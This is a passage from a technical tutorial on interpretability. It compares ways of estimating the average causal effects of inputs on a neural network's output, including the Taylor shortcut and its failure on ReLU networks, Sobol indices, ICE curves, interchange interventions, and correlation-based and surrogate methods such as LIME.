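Setting an input to α changes that input's entry in μ to α and its row and column in C to zero, because a constant doesn't vary. If no input causes another, the other means and covariances stay as they are in the data, so one can compute them once and reuse them.

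The shortcut is exact on the running example. The only nonzero second derivative of 2a + b² is the one taken twice with respect to b, which is 2.

- Setting a to α gives f(μ) = 2α. The variance of b is 1, so the second term is ½ · 2 · 1 = 1, and the total is 2α + 1.
- Setting b to β gives f(μ) = β². The variance of b is now zero, so the second term vanishes and the total is β².
- Setting c to any value gives f(μ) = 0 and a second term of 1, so the total is 1.

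Zeroing the covariances matters most when correlated inputs interact. For the earlier model that multiplies a by c, it gives the correct answer of 0 instead of 0.9.

Computing a Hessian for k inputs takes about k backward passes, the operation that training uses to compute slopes. Each value therefore takes about k passes instead of n. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image and 60,000 training images, that means about 784 passes instead of 60,000.

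The shortcut doesn't reduce the sampling error, though, because its means and covariances come from the same rows the direct method would use. For a quadratic function like the running example, the two methods give the same number from the same sample.

### Where the shortcut fails

The running example suits the shortcut because it has no terms beyond the second order. Suppose the model is 2a + b⁴ instead. When someone sets a, the term b⁴ averages 3, because that is the mean fourth power of a standard normal variable. But the shortcut gives 0 for this term, because b⁴ and its second derivative, 12b², are both 0 at the mean of b. It uses only the function's behaviour at b = 0, where b⁴ is flat, and so misses the steep rise on either side.

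Replacing b⁴ with max(0, b) gives a function that is zero for negative b and equal to b otherwise. Its mean is about 0.40. The shortcut again gives 0, since the function is 0 at b = 0 and has no curvature on either side of that point. (At the point itself there is a kink and no second derivative, but software normally returns 0.)

These two errors don't change the ACE of a, because they lower its whole effect curve by a constant, which the baseline removes. When inputs interact, the error changes with α, so the baseline no longer removes it. For example, in the model max(0, a + 2b − 2), the mean of b is 0, so the shortcut gives max(0, α − 2).

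| Value of a | Interventional expectation | Taylor shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0 |

The true curve rises at least fortyfold over this range, but the shortcut's curve is flat, so every ACE computed from the shortcut's curve is zero. An input that the model ignores also gets a score of zero.

#### Networks built from ReLU units

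This last model is a single rectified linear unit, or ReLU, one of the most common building blocks of neural networks. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero. A network of ReLUs computes a function made of linear pieces joined at kinks, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) points out that methods based on the Hessian therefore can't detect any interaction between inputs in these networks.

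The second term of the Taylor shortcut is therefore always zero, which leaves only f(μ), the network's output for one artificial record in which x equals α and every other input is set to its average. That record may be nothing like a real case. With images, it would be the blurred average of all the training pictures, with one pixel changed.

A classifier usually turns its scores into probabilities with a smooth final step. The Hessian of a probability is then not zero, but it reflects only the curvature of that step, not the kinks before it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume smooth units in their derivation, but the network in their flower-classification experiment uses ReLU.

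The usual remedy is to replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation before differentiating. *Explaining Explanations* uses SoftPlus, (1/s) · log(1 + eˢᶻ), whose rounded corner gets sharper as s increases. This barely changes the network's outputs or slopes, but the Taylor shortcut is still inaccurate. For max(0, b), the correct answer is 0.40, but the shortcut applied to SoftPlus gives 0.69/s + s/8, which is about 0.82 for s = 1, 1.32 for s = 10, and never below 0.59. A sharper corner is closer to ReLU but has a larger second derivative at the kink, so the result gets worse. *H-Sets* (2026), which looks for groups of interacting features in images, uses a different smooth function because it made the explanations less noisy, so the answer evidently depends on the choice of smoothing.

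*SmoothHess* (2023) smooths the network's output instead of its units, by averaging the output over normally distributed changes to the input. If the inputs are also normally distributed, and the changes have the same covariances as the inputs after the intervention, then the smoothed output at μ is the interventional expectation, and a Taylor series is no longer needed.

Another approach is to follow the distribution of values through the network layer by layer, which avoids both sampling and dependence on a single point. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) does this by tracking means, covariances and higher-order quantities of the same kind. For a ReLU unit with a standard normal input, this gives the correct mean output of 0.40. In networks with random weights and 256 units per layer, the best versions of the method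 beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four, using the same amount of computation. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method also requires inputs whose distribution has a known formula, and its guarantees apply to random weights. Extending it to trained networks and ordinary datasets remains an open problem, so for now it can't replace the direct method.

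### Avoiding the full Hessian

For a network with smooth units, computing the Hessian still takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues observe that the shortcut requires only the trace of HC, not the individual entries of the Hessian.

They first split C into independent directions of variation v₁, v₂ and so on, each scaled to the amount of variation along it. The trace is then the sum of the function's curvatures along these directions. To get the curvature along v, they evaluate the network at μ and at a small step ε to either side:

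[f(μ + εv) + f(μ − εv) − 2f(μ)] / ε²

Modern libraries can run all the directions together, so the calculation takes three forward passes, two of them on a batch with one entry per direction. On an MNIST network with four hidden layers, each computation took 0.04 seconds, compared with 3.04 seconds using the exact Hessian. At those speeds, 50 values of each of the 784 pixels would take 26 minutes instead of 33 hours.

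A plot in the paper shows near-perfect agreement between the fast and exact versions of the second-order term. This confirms that the fast version computes the term correctly, but it does not show that the Taylor formula gives the right mean.

#### The size of the step

Chattopadhyay and colleagues set ε to one millionth, which may be far too small for a computer's arithmetic. The formula subtracts nearly equal numbers, leaving mostly rounding error, and then magnifies that error by dividing by ε², one trillionth.

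Mikulski and Uhl (2026) analyse this trade-off in choosing the step size ε in *Derivative Computation in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*. A large step approximates the curvature poorly, with an error proportional to ε², while a small step magnifies the rounding error, in proportion to 1/ε² for second derivatives. The best step is proportional to the fourth root of the machine epsilon, which is the gap between 1 and the next number the computer can represent. This root is about 0.02 in single precision and 0.0001 in double precision, though the best step also depends on the function.

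With a step of one millionth and an output near 1, the rounding error is around 0.0002 in double precision, which is tolerable. In single precision, the numerator is either zero or at least about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the computed curvature is either zero or at least 60,000. PyTorch, the library used in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' published code, defaults to single precision. The agreement in their plot suggests that they used double precision there, but someone reimplementing the method could easily overlook the need for it.

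Kinks cause a separate problem. For max(0, b) at b = 0, the fraction is ε/ε², or one million, so the estimated mean is 500,000. A kink exactly at the mean is unlikely in practice, but the example shows that a tiny step is unsuitable for such functions, because it measures the curvature at a point when the goal is an average over the whole spread of the data. A step of √3 standard deviations would give the correct mean of 3 for b⁴ and about 0.29 for max(0, b), which is much closer to the true mean.

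Newer software can avoid the step. *Collapsing Taylor Mode Automatic Differentiation* (Dangel, Zeinhofer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that carries slopes and curvatures forward through the network together with the values, and adds up the curvatures at each layer instead of at the end. The method computes the exact trace without constructing the Hessian. This removes the rounding problem but not the errors of the Taylor formula, so the second term would still be zero for a ReLU network.

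### Fitting a curve

The direct method and the shortcut both give the interventional expectation at one input value at a time. To avoid repeating the calculation for every new value, Chattopadhyay and colleagues compute it at evenly spaced values and fit a polynomial to the results. They call the fitted curves causal regressors. Their flower classifier has four inputs and three classes, so it needs twelve regressors. Once they have fitted the curves, they can find the ACE of a new flower's petal width without running the network again.

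They choose the polynomial's order by Bayesian model selection. They score each candidate order by its marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the computed points averaged over the coefficients that seem plausible in advance. A high-order polynomial can take many shapes, so it gives less probability to any particular one. It scores highest only if lower orders fit the points poorly. For b in the running example, the points lie on β², so order 2 should score highest.

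The AIE under a uniform distribution then follows by integration. If the fitted curve is w₀ + w₁α + w₂α² + …, each power contributes its coefficient times its mean over the range:

AIE = Σ wⱼ · (highʲ⁺¹ − lowʲ⁺¹) / ((j + 1)(high − low))

For b, the only nonzero coefficient is w₂ = 1, and the AIE over [−2, 2] is (8 + 8)/(3 · 4) = 4/3, as before. The polynomial must include a constant term w₀, because otherwise it could not match the curve for a, 2α + 1. The sum printed in the 2019 paper omits this term and starts at the first power.

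The fit also gives a variance at each value, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest computing more points where the variance is high. The variance measures how well the computed points determine the curve, not whether those points are correct. For example, the Taylor shortcut gives five points at exactly zero for the single ReLU unit above, and a flat line fits them perfectly.

Polynomials also suit some models better than others. A decision tree's effect curve is a staircase, and a polynomial fitted to it tends to ripple. Chattopadhyay and colleagues mention splines, which join short polynomial pieces, as an alternative. Connecting the computed points with straight lines and taking the area underneath is often enough. With 41 points for b, this gives an AIE of 1.335. Averaging the same points gives 1.4, because the two end points then count for too much.

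### Models that feed on their own outputs

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of the earlier steps. If its outputs never become inputs, one can treat the inputs at different times as separate and proceed as above. But a forecasting network often uses its prediction for one moment as its input for the next, so changing one input also changes later ones.

Suppose a network predicts that the next value will be half the current one, and someone sets the value at noon to α. The prediction for one o'clock is α/2, which becomes the next input, so the prediction for two o'clock is α/4. If the input at one o'clock were still the recorded value, the value at noon would seem to have no effect on the prediction for two o'clock.

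The means and covariances in the training data are therefore no longer valid after an intervention, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues simulate new ones. For each value α:

1. Take every training sequence up to the time of the intervention. The past stays as recorded, because the intervention can't affect it.
2. Set the chosen input to α at that time.
3. Run the network forward, adding each output to the sequence as the next input.
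4. Compute the means and covariances of the inputs across the simulated sequences.
5. Put them into the Taylor formula.

Reddy and colleagues take the same approach when one input of an ordinary network causes another, and recompute the means and covariances from simulated data.

The last two steps seem unnecessary in the recurrent case. The simulation has already run the network on n sequences with the input set to α, so averaging the outputs at the time of interest gives the interventional expectation directly. The Taylor formula saves almost no computation here and adds approximation error.

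The amount of computation also grows with the length of the history, since every input at every earlier time needs its own simulations. Chattopadhyay and colleagues limit this by estimating how far back inputs still affect the output. For each sequence, they compute the matrix of derivatives of the current outputs with respect to the inputs at each earlier time, and find the longest lag at which the matrix's determinant isn't zero. They use the average of these lags over the dataset as the cutoff.

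This test can miss real influences. A determinant is zero whenever one row of the table is all zeros, so if the earlier inputs affect nine of ten outputs but not the tenth, the test treats them as having no influence. An average cutoff will also be too short for some sequences.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried the method on NASA flight recordings, with a network that predicts an aircraft's trajectory from its own previous predictions. The cutoff was about 20 seconds. In one flight, the runway was slippery and the pilot couldn't brake in time. For that flight, the network's prediction of sideways acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown depended strongly on the aircraft's acceleration, pitch and roll up to seven seconds earlier. A normal flight showed no such pattern. They say this agrees with the official flight data report. The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from a single anomalous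 flight, and a match with what happened to the aircraft is weak evidence about what the network computes.

### Adding integrated gradients

*Interpretable instance disease prediction based on causal feature selection and effect analysis* (Chen, Zhang and Qin, 2022) modifies the Taylor shortcut for medical data to address saturation. When a network is very confident, its output hardly responds to small changes, so its derivatives are close to zero even for inputs that matter.

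They therefore replace the slope at μ with one from integrated gradients. They average the slopes along a straight line from the input to a reference input of all zeros, multiply the average by the distance and take the absolute value. They then calculate the Hessian from the result and use it in the formula as before.

This repair has no clear justification, although saturation is a real weakness of the shortcut and another consequence of using a single point. The formula follows from a Taylor series, which requires the function's actual derivatives at μ. In the running example, the modified slope for b is b², whose derivative, 2b, is 0 at the mean. On this reading, the interventional expectation for a becomes 2α, whereas the original formula gives the exact value, 2α + 1. Taking the absolute value also discards the sign of the slope, and the all-zeros reference brings back the kind of arbitrary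 choice that the AIE was meant to avoid.

The study applies the method to simulated data, to 2,111 records on obesity (77% synthetic) and to records of 1,452 surgical patients, some with heart failure. In the simulations, the curves rose and fell where they should, given the formulas that generated the data, and an irrelevant input that the model had selected had an ACE of about zero. High variability in pulse, heart rate and blood oxygen during surgery raised the predicted risk of heart failure, which Chen and colleagues consider consistent with medical knowledge.

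These checks support the general shape of the curves, but not their heights. They also can't separate the method's errors from the network's, because a network may have learned something different from the formula or the textbook. A comparison with the direct method would have distinguished the two, and would have taken 1,452 model runs per value for the surgical patients.

### Which estimator to use

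For a model that takes little compute to run, the direct method is the best choice. It needs no derivatives or smoothness assumption, treats ReLU units like any others, and provides an estimate of its own error. Computing time is now rarely an obstacle for small networks. Testing fifty values of each MNIST pixel on a sample of 1,000 images takes about 39 million runs, which a modern graphics processor should finish in minutes for such a network. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used plain sampling for their digit-drawing network, where they could draw the other inputs at random from a known distribution.

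The required accuracy can determine the number of rows. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 2, an interval of ±0.1 takes about 1,600 rows, even if the dataset has millions. It makes sense to start with a few hundred and add more only if the interval is too wide to answer the question. For tree ensembles, the exact algorithms make sampling unnecessary.

The Taylor shortcut is worth considering when each run takes a lot of compute, the units are smooth and the number of inputs is much smaller than the number of rows that sampling would need. Even then, it is sensible to check the shortcut against a few direct averages at the ends and middle of the range, because its result doesn't show whether it has failed.

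## From an effect curve to a ranking of variables

Each ACE corresponds to one value of an input, so a curve computed at 50 values yields 50 ACEs. Ranking the inputs requires reducing each curve to a single score.

### Why the average ACE is always zero

Averaging an input's ACEs seems the natural choice, but we have already seen that the result is zero for every input. To prove it, let α follow the intervention distribution that defines the AIE. Then

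E_α[ACE(α)] = E_α[ E[y | do(x = α)] ] − AIE = AIE − AIE = 0

The average of the interventional expectation is the AIE by definition, and averaging the AIE leaves it unchanged because it is a constant. The proof requires no assumptions about the model, so it applies both to an input that determines the output and to one that the model ignores.

The result is at least useful for testing code. If the ACEs on a grid don't average to zero under the weights used for the baseline, the code has a bug, such as failing to divide by the range's width, as the 2019 pseudocode does.

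Averaging over a different distribution, or using a different baseline, can make the average nonzero but doesn't make it informative. In the running example, f = 2a + b², if the baseline is the AIE under the uniform distribution on [−2, 2] but the average is over each input's own distribution, the scores are 0 for a, −1/3 for b and 0 for c. With a fixed reference value of 0 and a uniform average, they are 0, 4/3 and 0. Both versions score a and c equally, because the effects of positive and negative values of a cancel.

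### Scores based on the size of the effect

Three simple scores avoid this cancellation:

- the mean absolute ACE, which averages the ACEs after dropping their signs
- the range of the effect curve, which is its highest point minus its lowest
- the variance of the effect curve, which equals the mean squared ACE, because the ACEs average to zero

For the running example, with each input uniform on [−2, 2], they are:

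| Input | Mean absolute ACE | Range | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 8 | 5.33 |
| b | 1.03 | 4 | 1.42 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ACE of a is 2α, and |α| averages 1, so the mean absolute ACE is 2. The curve for a runs from −3 to 5, with variance 4 × 16/12. The curve for b runs from 0 to 4, with variance 16/5 − (4/3)².

All three scores rank a above b and give c zero. The variance score for a is 3.75 times that for b, compared with about 2 times for the other scores, but only because variance squares the effects. The standard deviations, 2.31 and 1.19, also differ by a factor of about 2 and have the advantage of being in the output's units.

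The scores can disagree when an input has a large effect at only a small share of its values. Suppose one input adds 10 to the output in the top 1% of its values and nothing elsewhere, while another raises the output steadily from 0 to 4. The first input ranks higher by range, 10 to 4, but much lower by mean absolute ACE, 0.2 to 1. If the rare values are dangerous, such as an extreme potassium level, the range is probably the better score.

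Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, calls the range the maximal average causal effect (MACE) and defines it as the largest difference in interventional expectation between any two values of the variable. MACE needs no baseline or intervention distribution. Jansma notes that it measures how much power a variable has over the output, but not which interventions lead to which outcomes. It also requires limits on the permitted values, because if *a* could take any value, as a normal variable can, its MACE would be infinite.

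The range is also the score most vulnerable to sampling noise. With 1,000 fresh rows for each of 50 values, the flat curve for c would typically have a range of about 0.35 but a mean absolute ACE of about 0.06. Using the same rows for every value again fixes this.

Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, rank inputs by how far their effect curves are from flat. They measure this by the curve's standard deviation for continuous inputs and a quarter of its range for categorical ones. They tested the score on data simulated from 1 + 3x₁ − 5x₂ plus a little noise, with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1. The ratio of the scores should be 5/3, or about 1.67, and the estimate was 1.65. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, the top three inputs were the same as with the model's built-in importance measure, but two of them were swapped.

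However, the categorical rule seems to underrate yes-or-no inputs. It divides the range by four, but the standard deviation of two equally weighted points is half the distance between them. If asthma changes the mean predicted risk by 4 points, it scores 1, while a continuous input whose curve spends half its range at each of two levels 4 points apart scores about 2. Using the standard deviation for both kinds of input avoids this.

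Every ranking also depends on the values the inputs may take. If a and b both ranged over [−5, 5] instead of [−2, 2], b would come first by all three scores, because b² grows faster than 2a. The variances, for instance, would be 33.3 for a and 55.6 for b.

### Shares of the output's variance

Using each input's own distribution, instead of a uniform one, connects these scores to sensitivity analysis, the study of how much each input of a computer model contributes to the variation in its output. The first-order Sobol index of an input x is

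S = Var(E[y | x]) / Var(y)

If the inputs are independent, observing x = α and setting x to α give the same mean output. The numerator is therefore the variance of the effect curve, with α drawn from x's distribution.

Suppose for the moment that a and c in the running example are independent. Under standard normal distributions, the curve for a has variance 4, the curve for b has variance 2, and the output has variance 6. The indices are 4/6 for a, 2/6 for b and 0 for c. They sum to 1 because the model adds separate contributions from its inputs. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) describes the general case, in which the output's variance is the sum of a term for each input, a term for each pair of inputs, and so on up to a term for all the inputs together.

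The equivalence no longer holds with the example's actual correlation of 0.9 between a and c. The mean output given c is then 1.8c + 1, which has a variance of 3.24, so the usual formula gives c a share of 54%. Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, object to Sobol indices because conditioning on an input can't separate its causal influence from confounding.

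*Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues, 2021) describes versions of the index that exclude the effects of correlation. These correctly give c zero but also reduce a's share from 67% to 13%, because they count only the part of a's variation that can't be predicted from c. Computing the numerator from the effect curve gives 4 for a and 0 for c, whatever their correlation.

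The numerator is then easier to interpret than the share. In the model a + c, if the inputs have a correlation of −0.9, they nearly cancel, and the output's variance is only 0.2. Each effect curve has a variance of 1, so each input's share would be 500%.

### Reading the whole curve

A score can't show which values of an input raise the output, so the curves are useful too. Chattopadhyay and colleagues examined the curves for their flower classifier, a small network trained on the Iris dataset. The network predicts whether a flower is setosa, versicolor or virginica from the length and width of its petals and sepals (the leaf-like parts beneath the petals).

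Small petal lengths and widths had positive ACEs for setosa, moderate values had positive ACEs for versicolor, and large values had positive ACEs for virginica. Sepal width showed the reverse trend, with wide sepals favouring setosa and narrow ones favouring virginica. This also matches the flowers' actual measurements.

A high score for petal width would be the same whether wide petals counted for or against a species. It would also hide that mid-range values favour versicolor. Adding signed ACEs across species does not give an overall score either. If the three outputs are probabilities, they sum to 1, so the ACEs of any given petal width sum to zero across the species.

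Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared the curves with a decision tree trained on the same data. The tree separates the species mainly by thresholds on petal width. In each region where the tree predicts a species, the network's ACE of petal width for that species was strongly positive.

This agreement is reassuring but doesn't show that the curves describe the network accurately. The tree is a different model, and it could agree with the curves because both reflect an obvious pattern in the data. Iris is also an easy case, since splitting on one measurement at a time separates the species almost perfectly. The Taylor approximation is unreliable for a ReLU network like this one, so averaging the network's output directly over the 150 flowers would have been a better check.

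### What averaging hides

In the model g = ab, where a and b are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, setting a to α gives a mean output of α times the mean of b, which is zero. The effect curve for a is therefore flat, and so is the curve for b. Every ACE and every score in the table above is zero, even though a and b fully determine the output.

Raising a by one unit adds 3 to the output in a record with b = 3 and subtracts 3 in a record with b = −3. These two effects cancel when we average over b.

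Averaging completely hides the importance of both inputs here, even though Chattopadhyay and colleagues use this same product to argue for averaging. They argue that interactions can hide an input's importance in a single record.

The cancellation is complete only because the means are zero. If b had a mean of 1, the ACE of a would be α. But zero means are common, because analysts often standardise inputs before training.

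Interactions can also be missing from effect curves that aren't flat. Adding 10ab to the running example gives 2a + b² + 10ab, which has the same effect curves. But raising a by one unit, which always added 2 to the original model's output, now adds 2 + 10b, which is 12 when b = 1 and −8 when b = −1.

#### Total Sobol indices

The total Sobol index includes an input's interactions. It holds the other inputs fixed, measures how much the output varies as x varies, and averages this over the other inputs:

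T = E[Var(y | all inputs except x)] / Var(y)

For g = ab, holding b at β makes the output βa, which has variance β². This variance averages 1 over the values of b, and the variance of g is also 1, so a has a total index of 1, as does b. Bénesse and colleagues give the product as an example of a joint contribution, which appears as a gap between an input's first-order index (here 0) and its total index.

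The two total indices sum to 2 because each includes the whole interaction. Saha and colleagues prove that, when the inputs are independent, their measure, the intrinsic causal contribution, divides each interaction equally among the inputs involved. This measure would give a and b half each.

Puy and colleagues note that analysts use first-order indices to rank inputs and total indices to find inputs they can safely ignore. A total index of zero is enough to dismiss an input, at least for the distribution of inputs used, but a flat effect curve is not.

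Estimating the total index doesn't require an effect curve. The formula attributed to Jansen uses two model runs for each row, one with the original x and one with x replaced by an independent draw from its distribution. Half the mean squared difference between the two outputs estimates the index's numerator, because the squared difference between two independent draws averages twice the variance. With 20 inputs and 10,000 rows, this takes 210,000 runs, compared with 10 million for curves with 50 points each.

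Puy and colleagues compared eight such formulas on randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs, varying the number of runs and the input distributions. Jansen's was among the most accurate at ranking the inputs and at estimating the indices.

#### One curve per record

A total index shows that an input matters, but not how its effect varies. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) show this variation in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* by drawing a separate curve for each record, which plots the output as one input changes and the others stay fixed. They call these individual conditional expectation curves, and the average of these curves is the effect curve.

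For g = ab, each record's curve for a is a straight line through zero whose slope is that record's value of b. Some of the lines rise and others fall, and their average is flat.

If an input doesn't interact with the others, its curves all have the same shape and differ only in height. Differences in height can make differences in shape hard to see, so Goldstein and colleagues also shift the curves to meet at a chosen input value, or plot their slopes instead.

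They demonstrated the method on 1,000 simulated records with three independent inputs, each uniform between −1 and 1. The outcome was 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ plus noise when x₃ was negative, and 0.2x₁ + 5x₂ plus noise otherwise. They trained an ensemble of decision trees on these records. The model's effect curve for x₂ was nearly flat, but the individual curves split into a rising group and a falling group.

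Without the noise, one can calculate the indices from the formula. The first-order indices are 0.16% for x₁ and zero for x₂ and x₃, while the total indices are 0.16% for x₁ and 99.8% for each of the others. A ranking by effect curves would therefore put the least important input first.

With independent inputs, the first-order and total indices summarise the same set of curves. The first-order index uses the variance of the average curve, so opposite effects in the individual curves can cancel. The total index uses the average of the individual curves' variances.

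The same thing happens to a lesser degree in real data. Goldstein and colleagues examined a model of house prices in Boston's census tracts. The effect curve for the age of the homes was largely flat, with perhaps a slight decline. In the individual curves, the predicted price tended to rise with age in tracts whose homes had more rooms than the median, and to fall in the others. An analyst who saw only the average curve might have concluded that the model hardly used age.

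#### Setting several inputs at once

Another remedy is to intervene on inputs together. In the model ab, where a and b both lie in [−2, 2], each input alone has a MACE of zero, but the pair has a MACE of 8 because the product ranges from −4 to 4.

Jansma uses such differences to divide the effect of a group of inputs into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. A unique part comes from one input, a redundant part can be produced by any one of several inputs, and a synergistic part requires setting inputs together.

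One example is a logic gate that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If each input is independently 1 with probability p, the MACE of either input is |1 − 2p|, and the MACE of the pair is 1. At p = 0.5, neither input has any average effect alone, so all the power is synergistic. At p = 0.1, the MACE of each input is 0.8. Jansma defines the redundant part as the smaller of the two individual effects, so 0.8 is redundant and the remaining 0.2 is synergistic. The split changes even though the gate is the same, because at p = 0.1 the other input is usually 0, which makes the effect of setting one input predictable.

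Jansma also applied the decomposition to a language model that scores the sentiment of sentences, adding words to 25 openings such as "this movie is". The decomposition for "not bad" had a negative redundant part, because the model associates both words with negative sentiment, and a strong positive synergistic part, which comes from their combination and would not appear in scores for the separate words.

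The number of possible parts grows from 4 with two inputs to 18 with three and 166 with four. Jansma considers about five inputs the limit, so for models with more, one would first need to choose a few inputs to study together.

### Equal effects from different structures

Even knowing exactly how much each variable affects the output may not tell us what the variable does inside the network. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) show this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds four whole numbers from 0 to 9. One hidden unit adds the first two numbers, another adds the last two, and the output adds these sums.

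For the input (3, 4, 5, 2), both hidden units equal 7 and the output is 14. Integrated gradients gives each unit a score of 7, although the units combine different inputs. Geiger and colleagues argue that a single number for each unit can't show how the network combines information, though they don't consider the equal scores a flaw in integrated gradients.

The paper does the calculation only for integrated gradients, but the argument extends easily to average causal effects, which it mentions as an alternative. If all four numbers are independent and uniform from 0 to 9, each hidden unit averages 9. Setting either unit to α gives a mean output of α + 9, so their effect curves are identical. With each unit's own distribution as the intervention distribution, both have an ACE of −2 at the value 7. Their total indices and sets of individual curves are also equal, so the remedies for interactions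 don't distinguish the units either.

Geiger and colleagues instead propose testing a hypothesis about the algorithm the network follows. They run the network on one input, replace a hidden unit's value with its value from a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. They call this an interchange intervention.

Suppose the original input is (3, 4, 5, 2) and the replacement value comes from a run on (6, 2, 1, 1). If the unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, the output should become 8 + 7 = 15. If it holds the sum of the last two, the output should become 7 + 2 = 9. The result distinguishes the two units because, unlike an effect curve, it depends on which input produced the replacement value and not just on the value itself.

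They also applied the method to BERT, a language model, after training it to judge the logical relation between pairs of sentences. For nearly every intermediate step they tested, they found a location in the network that behaved as it should under the hypothesised algorithm on a substantial subset of 1,000 examples. This finding is much more specific than knowing that a location affects the output, but it takes more work, because it requires a hypothesis about the algorithm and a search for the units that might carry out each step. An effect curve requires neither, so it can still be a sensible way to decide which variables to investigate first.

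## Comparison with correlation, conditional expectation and fitted surrogates

An even less demanding way to choose variables is to look at how each one varies with the output in existing records, which requires no new model runs and no hypothesis about the network. Scores based on this approach are called correlational importance measures. The most common is the correlation coefficient, which ranges from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two quantities follow a straight line.

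### Correlation and conditional expectation

In the running example, f = 2a + b², the output has a variance of 6 and a standard deviation of about 2.45. Its covariance with a is 2. Its covariance with c is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, because c tends to be high when a is. Dividing by the standard deviation gives correlations of 0.82 and 0.73. The covariance with b is the mean of b³, which is zero because positive and negative values cancel.

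| Input | Correlation with output | Mean output when the input happens to equal α | Mean output when someone sets the input to α |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.82 | 2α + 1 | 2α + 1 |
| b | 0 | α² | α² |
| c | 0.73 | 1.8α + 1 | 1 |

Correlation ranks a first, c close behind, and b last. The ranking is wrong about c, which the model ignores and which scores high because it is correlated with a, and about b, which gets no credit because its influence isn't linear.

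The conditional expectation, in the third column, corrects only the error about b. The curve for c still rises by 1.8 per unit, although E[f | do(c = γ)] is 1 for every γ. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, compares this to omitted-variable bias, where a regression attributes the influence of an omitted variable to one that was included. Mutual information, which is zero only when two quantities are independent, also detects the influence of b but wrongly attributes influence to c. Collecting more records doesn't remove the error about c, because the correlation for c converges to 0.73, not to zero.

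An informative input can also have no effect on a trained network's output. Chattopadhyay and colleagues generated sequences whose first three values were all near 1 for one class and all near −1 for the other, followed by noise. They trained a small recurrent network on these sequences, and it classified 98.94% correctly. Each of the three values nearly determines the class, so each must correlate strongly with the network's output. But the third value had an ACE of zero. Replacing it with noise changed none of a million predictions, while replacing the first changed 1,956 and replacing the second changed 9.

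### When the two kinds of score agree

The two curves agree for b because it is independent of the other inputs. They also agree for a, which correlates with c, because c doesn't affect the output, so independence isn't necessary. The curves differ when another input that varies with the one being measured also affects the output.

When an input's values are randomly assigned, as in a drug trial, its conditional and interventional expectations agree. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) prove a version of this in *Null importance*. They show that a randomly assigned input is independent of the output exactly when setting it never changes the distribution of outputs.

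The effect curve must be straight for the correlation coefficient to give the right size of effect as well. For a, the squared correlation is 0.67, which equals the share of the output's variance that a's effect curve accounts for. For b, the squared correlation is 0, but the effect curve accounts for 0.33 of the variance.

### Fitting a simple model to a complex one

A surrogate is a simple model fitted to the outputs of a complex one, so that people can read the simple model instead. Chattopadhyay and colleagues object to surrogates based on regression, on the ground that regression "only learns correlations in data". We can test this on the running example by fitting its outputs with ordinary least squares. With plenty of records, the slopes are:

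| Terms in the fit | a | b | c | b² | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2 | 0 | 0 | – | 67% |
| b, c | – | 0 | 1.8 | – | 54% |
| a, b, c, b² | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The fit on all three inputs gives c its correct score of zero, despite the correlation of 0.73. Multiple regression compares records that differ in c but not in a, and among those records c makes no difference. The fit misses b because it allows only straight lines, and adding a b² term fixes this. Leaving out the input a gives c a slope of 1.8, the slope of the conditional expectation. So the objection seems wrong as a general statement about regression, because the errors come from a missing input or the wrong functional form.

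A fit with the wrong form can also credit an input that the model ignores. Suppose the model ignores a fourth input d, which always equals b² in the data. A linear fit on a, b, c and d then gives d a slope of 1 and explains all the variance, but setting d would never change the output. Adding b² to the fit doesn't help, because b² is identical to d in the data and the regression has no basis for dividing the credit between them. Separating them requires running the model on inputs where d and b² differ.

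Simulations by Raskutti and colleagues show both results. They used the lasso, a form of linear regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero. In one dataset, every relevant input was highly correlated with another input that wasn't in the formula for the outcome, and the lasso correctly gave those other inputs coefficients of zero. In another, the outcome depended on the squares of some inputs, and the lasso gave weight to noisy copies of those squares that were also in the data.

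A low share of variance explained is a warning sign. A trained model's output normally has no noise, so a surrogate with all the inputs and the right form should explain all the variance. The first two fits in the table fall well short of that. However, the example with d shows that even a perfect fit does not guarantee that the surrogate correctly identifies what drives the output.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues use regression themselves when they fit polynomials to interventional expectations. The resulting curves aren't correlational, because the analyst chose the input values, and the same is true of the surrogates they criticise.

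### LIME

The best-known surrogate method is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced to explain single predictions. It works as follows:

1. Make many altered versions of the input, for instance by deleting random words from a text or greying out patches of an image.
2. Run the model on each version.
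3. Give more weight to versions that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model with few terms to the weighted outputs, and report its coefficients.

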